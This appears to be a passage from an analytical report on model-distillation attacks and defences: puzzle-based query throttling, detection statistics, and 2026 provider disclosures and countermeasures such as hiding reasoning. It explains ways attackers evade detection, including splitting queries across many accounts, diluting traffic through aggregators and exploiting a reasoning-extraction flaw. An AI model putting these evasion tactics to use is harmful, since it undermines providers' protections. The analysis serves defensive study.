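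3. It converts $x$ into a computing time with the function $f(x) = a^x$. With $a = 1.0075$, the value used in the experiments, every 93 units of difference double the time.
4. It converts the time into a difficulty level $k$ and sends a puzzle.
5. The user's computer solves the puzzle, and the server checks the solution and releases the answers.

The puzzle is a version of HashCash, which Bitcoin also uses. It relies on a hash function, which scrambles any text into a fixed number of bits. The server sends some text, and the user's computer tries different endings until the hash starts with $k$ zeros. Each attempt succeeds with probability $1/2^k$, so a solution takes $2^k$ attempts on average, or about a million for $k = 20$. The server can check a solution by computing one hash. Solving times vary by chance, and about one puzzle in 20 takes more than three times the average.

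### Measured delays

In the tests, the honest user sent random images from the same source as the victim's training data. The semi-supervised attacker also had images from that source, while Knockoff Nets used public images from elsewhere. The last column shows the accuracy of a surrogate trained on the victim's answers.

| Victim's task | Sender | Queries | Time without puzzles | Time with puzzles | Surrogate accuracy |
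|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | honest user | 10,000 | 74 s | 84 s | 98.4% |
| Digits | semi-supervised attack | 8,000 | 59 s | 67 s | 99.5% |
| Digits | Knockoff Nets | 10,000 | 74 s | 5.9 h | 98.7% |
| House numbers | honest user | 24,000 | 13.9 min | 14.3 min | 95.6% |
| House numbers | Knockoff Nets | 24,000 | 13.9 min | 9.3 h | 92.5% |
| CIFAR10 | honest user | 9,000 | 148 s | 182 s | 65.7% |
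| CIFAR10 | semi-supervised attack | 8,000 | 132 s | 163 s | 91.7% |
| CIFAR10 | Knockoff Nets | 9,000 | 148 s | 6.6 h | 64.0% |
| CIFAR10 | Knockoff Nets | 30,000 | 8.2 min | 23.9 h | 87.8% |
| CIFAR10 | generated images | 20 million | 3.7 days | 34 days | 87.2% |

With the puzzles, the honest user waited 3–23% longer, well within the twofold limit Dziedzic and colleagues had set. Knockoff Nets took 40 to 289 times as long. But the semi-supervised attacker waited only slightly longer and produced the best copy on both tasks. An honest user who kept the 10,000 answers about digits could also train a surrogate with 98.4% accuracy, after a wait of 84 seconds.

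The delays are also a smaller obstacle than the ratios make them seem, because a day of computing on one machine costs little. Dziedzic and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can also distribute the puzzles among several machines.

### Who else pays for the puzzle

The measure can't distinguish an attacker from an honest customer with unfamiliar images. On CIFAR10, 9,000 Knockoff Nets queries had a total privacy cost only 18% higher than the honest user's, but took 131 times as long as the honest user's queries. An honest customer with blurred photographs could have an equally high privacy cost and wait 6.6 hours instead of three minutes.

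Because the server uses the absolute difference, unusually easy queries also lead to harder puzzles. The Papernot attack on digits had a lower privacy cost than the honest user but took 91 seconds instead of 84. Because the function is exponential, larger differences lead to much longer puzzles. Taken literally, it would give the Knockoff Nets attacker on digits a 22-year puzzle, so the system that Dziedzic and colleagues tested presumably capped the difficulty.

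Because the function is exponential, attackers can also reduce their work by using several accounts. If one account has a difference of 1,000, its next puzzle takes 1,758 units of work. If ten accounts each have a difference of 100, their next puzzles take 2.1 units each, or 21 in total. Dziedzic and colleagues suggest setting the work for each query separately instead of by the account's total, but leave testing this to future work.

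Puzzles also delay customers with slow computers more than those with fast ones, and they waste electricity. The authors propose a variant in which the customer's processor proves that it has waited, but this needs special hardware. The model's owner also has to do extra computation. Estimating how much information each query reveals took 50 to 250 teacher models in the experiments, and a language-model provider could hardly train that many copies of its model.

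### What Anthropic disclosed in February 2026

Providers' disclosures from 2026 show how they respond to real campaigns. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of distilling its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading of answers, rewording of politically sensitive questions |
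| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | use of tools, coding, computer vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding by AI agents, use of tools |

The over 16 million exchanges average about 670 per account, but the number per account varied widely. Moonshot used only hundreds of accounts, so its accounts must have averaged more than 3,400 exchanges each.

An account with 670 queries is too small to fill a 1,500-query window, but it fills six 100-query windows. In the June 2026 tests, MMD caught nearly all 100-query windows when the attacker sent at least half of the queries. Monitoring each account separately might catch some of these campaigns. However, many accounts came from commercial proxy services that resell access to Claude, and one such network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. That network mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests, which lowers the attacker's share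 of the queries in each account.

Anthropic gives an example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its insights with complete reasoning. Any customer might send it, but Anthropic became suspicious because variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. If 300 accounts sent 30,000 variations, each would have sent only 100 on average, so the pattern would be clearest in the combined traffic.

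Anthropic relied mainly on other evidence to identify the companies. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronized traffic. Request metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic also used internet addresses and reports from industry partners. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

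Anthropic responded with classifiers for distillation patterns and tools to detect coordinated accounts. It also tightened identity checks on educational accounts, security researchers and startups, because attackers had often used those routes. These checks also burden honest students and small firms. Anthropic published no true or false positive rates in February, and said that new accounts replace the ones it bans.

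### Four prompts per user

The campaign OpenAI disclosed in September involved far fewer prompts per account. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes attempts to extract protected reasoning, the record a model produces while working through a task. OpenAI withholds this record from users. It helps other developers train a copy of the model because it contains steps that the final answer leaves out.

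OpenAI first saw the activity in early July 2026. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company counted 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users on July 24 and 25, all fitting one extraction pattern. That is an average of four prompts per user, too few for any of the batch detectors in the earlier experiments to judge an account. By July 28 the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000, and OpenAI said it had fully disrupted the campaign.

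The prompts shared a recognisable trick that exploited a flaw in how the service protected reasoning between conversations. OpenAI could therefore look for the trick without first learning what normal traffic looks like. It also fixed the flaw, and the fix works even against accounts it hadn't identified. Its other measures were bans, stricter controls on new accounts and wider network monitoring.

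OpenAI linked a core group of the accounts to people working for Moonshot, but Johnson notes that it gave no technical evidence for this. OpenAI also said it was unclear whether all the activity was related.

### Traffic spread over many providers

In the joint advisory, also from September, the NSA, CISA and FBI say that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens (the word fragments that models process) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The companies allegedly send their requests through the developers' own interfaces, cloud platforms and aggregators, which offer many models through one service, and switch routes when a provider blocks one.

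Aggregators obscure who sent a request, which makes detection harder because the model's owner may be unable to separate one attacker's queries from everyone else's. Suppose an attacker's queries make up 50% of the traffic on its own account but only 5% of the aggregator's combined traffic. MMD's ratio of signal to error grows with $\rho^2 n$, so the owner would need a window 100 times as long to detect the attack equally well in the combined traffic.

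The agencies recommend that providers, cloud platforms and aggregators compare their records. They also list signs of abuse that providers can detect without reading queries, such as heavy use relative to the subscription, maximum use from a new account's first day, and volumes typical of a large business. A startup that launches a popular product could show all of these signs. If providers share lists of suspicious accounts, one provider's mistake could also lead others to cut off that startup.

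### Replies and doubts

The accused companies have said little publicly. AI CERTs, a certification company, reports that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax stayed publicly silent about the February accusations, and that no independent forensic report had verified the evidence. Johnson asked Moonshot about OpenAI's claims, but the article contains no reply. Silence isn't evidence for or against the accusations, and providers have a commercial interest in how the public sees their rivals.

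Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee in April that there was strong evidence that Chinese companies distil American models, but that distillation was far from the only factor. The joint advisory describes distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy. The disagreement is about how much the companies gained from it, which counts of accounts and exchanges don't measure.

### Hiding the reasoning

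In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gave "early evidence" that new methods had reduced the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) explains that this reduction is in the number of reasoning tokens extracted. Anthropic credits safeguards that restrict access to Claude's reasoning. It also banned tens of thousands of accounts, according to 杨 (2026) in *Anthropic 推出新防护措施，模型蒸馏攻击窃取数据量最高降低 99%*.

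Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) reports that Anthropic published a false positive rate of under 0.1% for the classifiers. It also reports that Anthropic may still block legitimate requests and charge for them, even though the developer receives no response.

Even a rate this low can matter to developers whose programs make many requests. If the rate applies to each request and the errors are independent, a program that makes 200 requests to finish a task would have up to an 18% chance of being wrongly blocked at least once. In practice, the errors probably fall mostly on developers whose work resembles extraction, such as those who ask for detailed reasoning.

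OpenAI followed with *Combatting adversarial distillation* in November. O’Shei (2026) summarises the results in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*. In OpenAI's internal tests, the success rate of attempts to extract protected reasoning fell from 54.0% on GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% on GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI also trained smaller models on coding and defensive security tasks, and those that learned from exact reasoning outperformed those that learned from summaries. This suggests that hiding the reasoning makes copies worse.

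Classifiers now check for leaked reasoning when the model calls an outside tool, and the service drops protected reasoning if a user edits an earlier message. O'Shei objects that developers pay for these tokens and need them to supervise agents. The first sign that an agent is going wrong is often in its reasoning, so a developer who can't see the reasoning may notice the problem only after the agent has done damage.

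OpenAI also continues to ban accounts. 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026) reports bans of thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, often whole networks at a time. Banning a whole network prevents its other accounts from continuing the attack, but wrongly linking an account to the network could get an uninvolved customer banned.

### How much credit query distributions deserve

The providers combined several kinds of evidence and protection, and only some of them depend on how queries are distributed.

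| Evidence or protection | Examples | Depends on the distribution of queries? |
|---|---|---|
| Query content | many variations of one prompt, concentration on a few skills | yes |
| Query content | a known trick for extracting reasoning | no, one query can be enough |
| Account and payment data | shared payment methods, internet addresses, use relative to subscription | no |
| Coordination across accounts | the same prompts or timing in many accounts | partly |
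| Limits on what the model reveals | hidden reasoning, checks on outputs, repaired flaws | no |

Query distributions probably helped most in February, when Anthropic described repetition and narrow focus as hallmarks of an attack. Even then, the content of the queries couldn't establish intent. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes in its *Issue Brief* (2026) that developers sometimes authorise distillation, for example to make smaller models for specialised fields. Authorised and unauthorised distillation can use identical prompts, in which case only the provider's contracts distinguish them.

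The October and November figures are weak evidence of how well query monitoring works. Both measure how much reasoning attackers obtained, and a provider could achieve the same reduction by hiding reasoning from everyone, without detecting any attackers. Neither figure measures what attackers learn from final answers, which customers must still receive.

The 90–99% figure may also overstate the reduction, because a provider can count only the extraction it recognises. Suppose distillers take 100 million reasoning tokens a month and the provider recognises 80% of them. Later they take 50 million, but hide so well that the provider recognises only 10%. The counted tokens fall from 80 million to 5 million, a 94% reduction, while the real reduction is 50%. Anthropic's safeguards may well have done better than this, but the published percentage can't rule out such a case.

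Providers could measure how much query monitoring contributes with data they already have. Accounts they caught through shared payment methods or internet addresses provide examples of real attacks that were identified without looking at the queries. A provider could run a detector on those accounts and on verified customers, using only the text of the queries, and publish the TPR at a fixed FPR. The sample would still omit attackers who hid their payments well, but it would be more realistic than the simulated attacks in published experiments.
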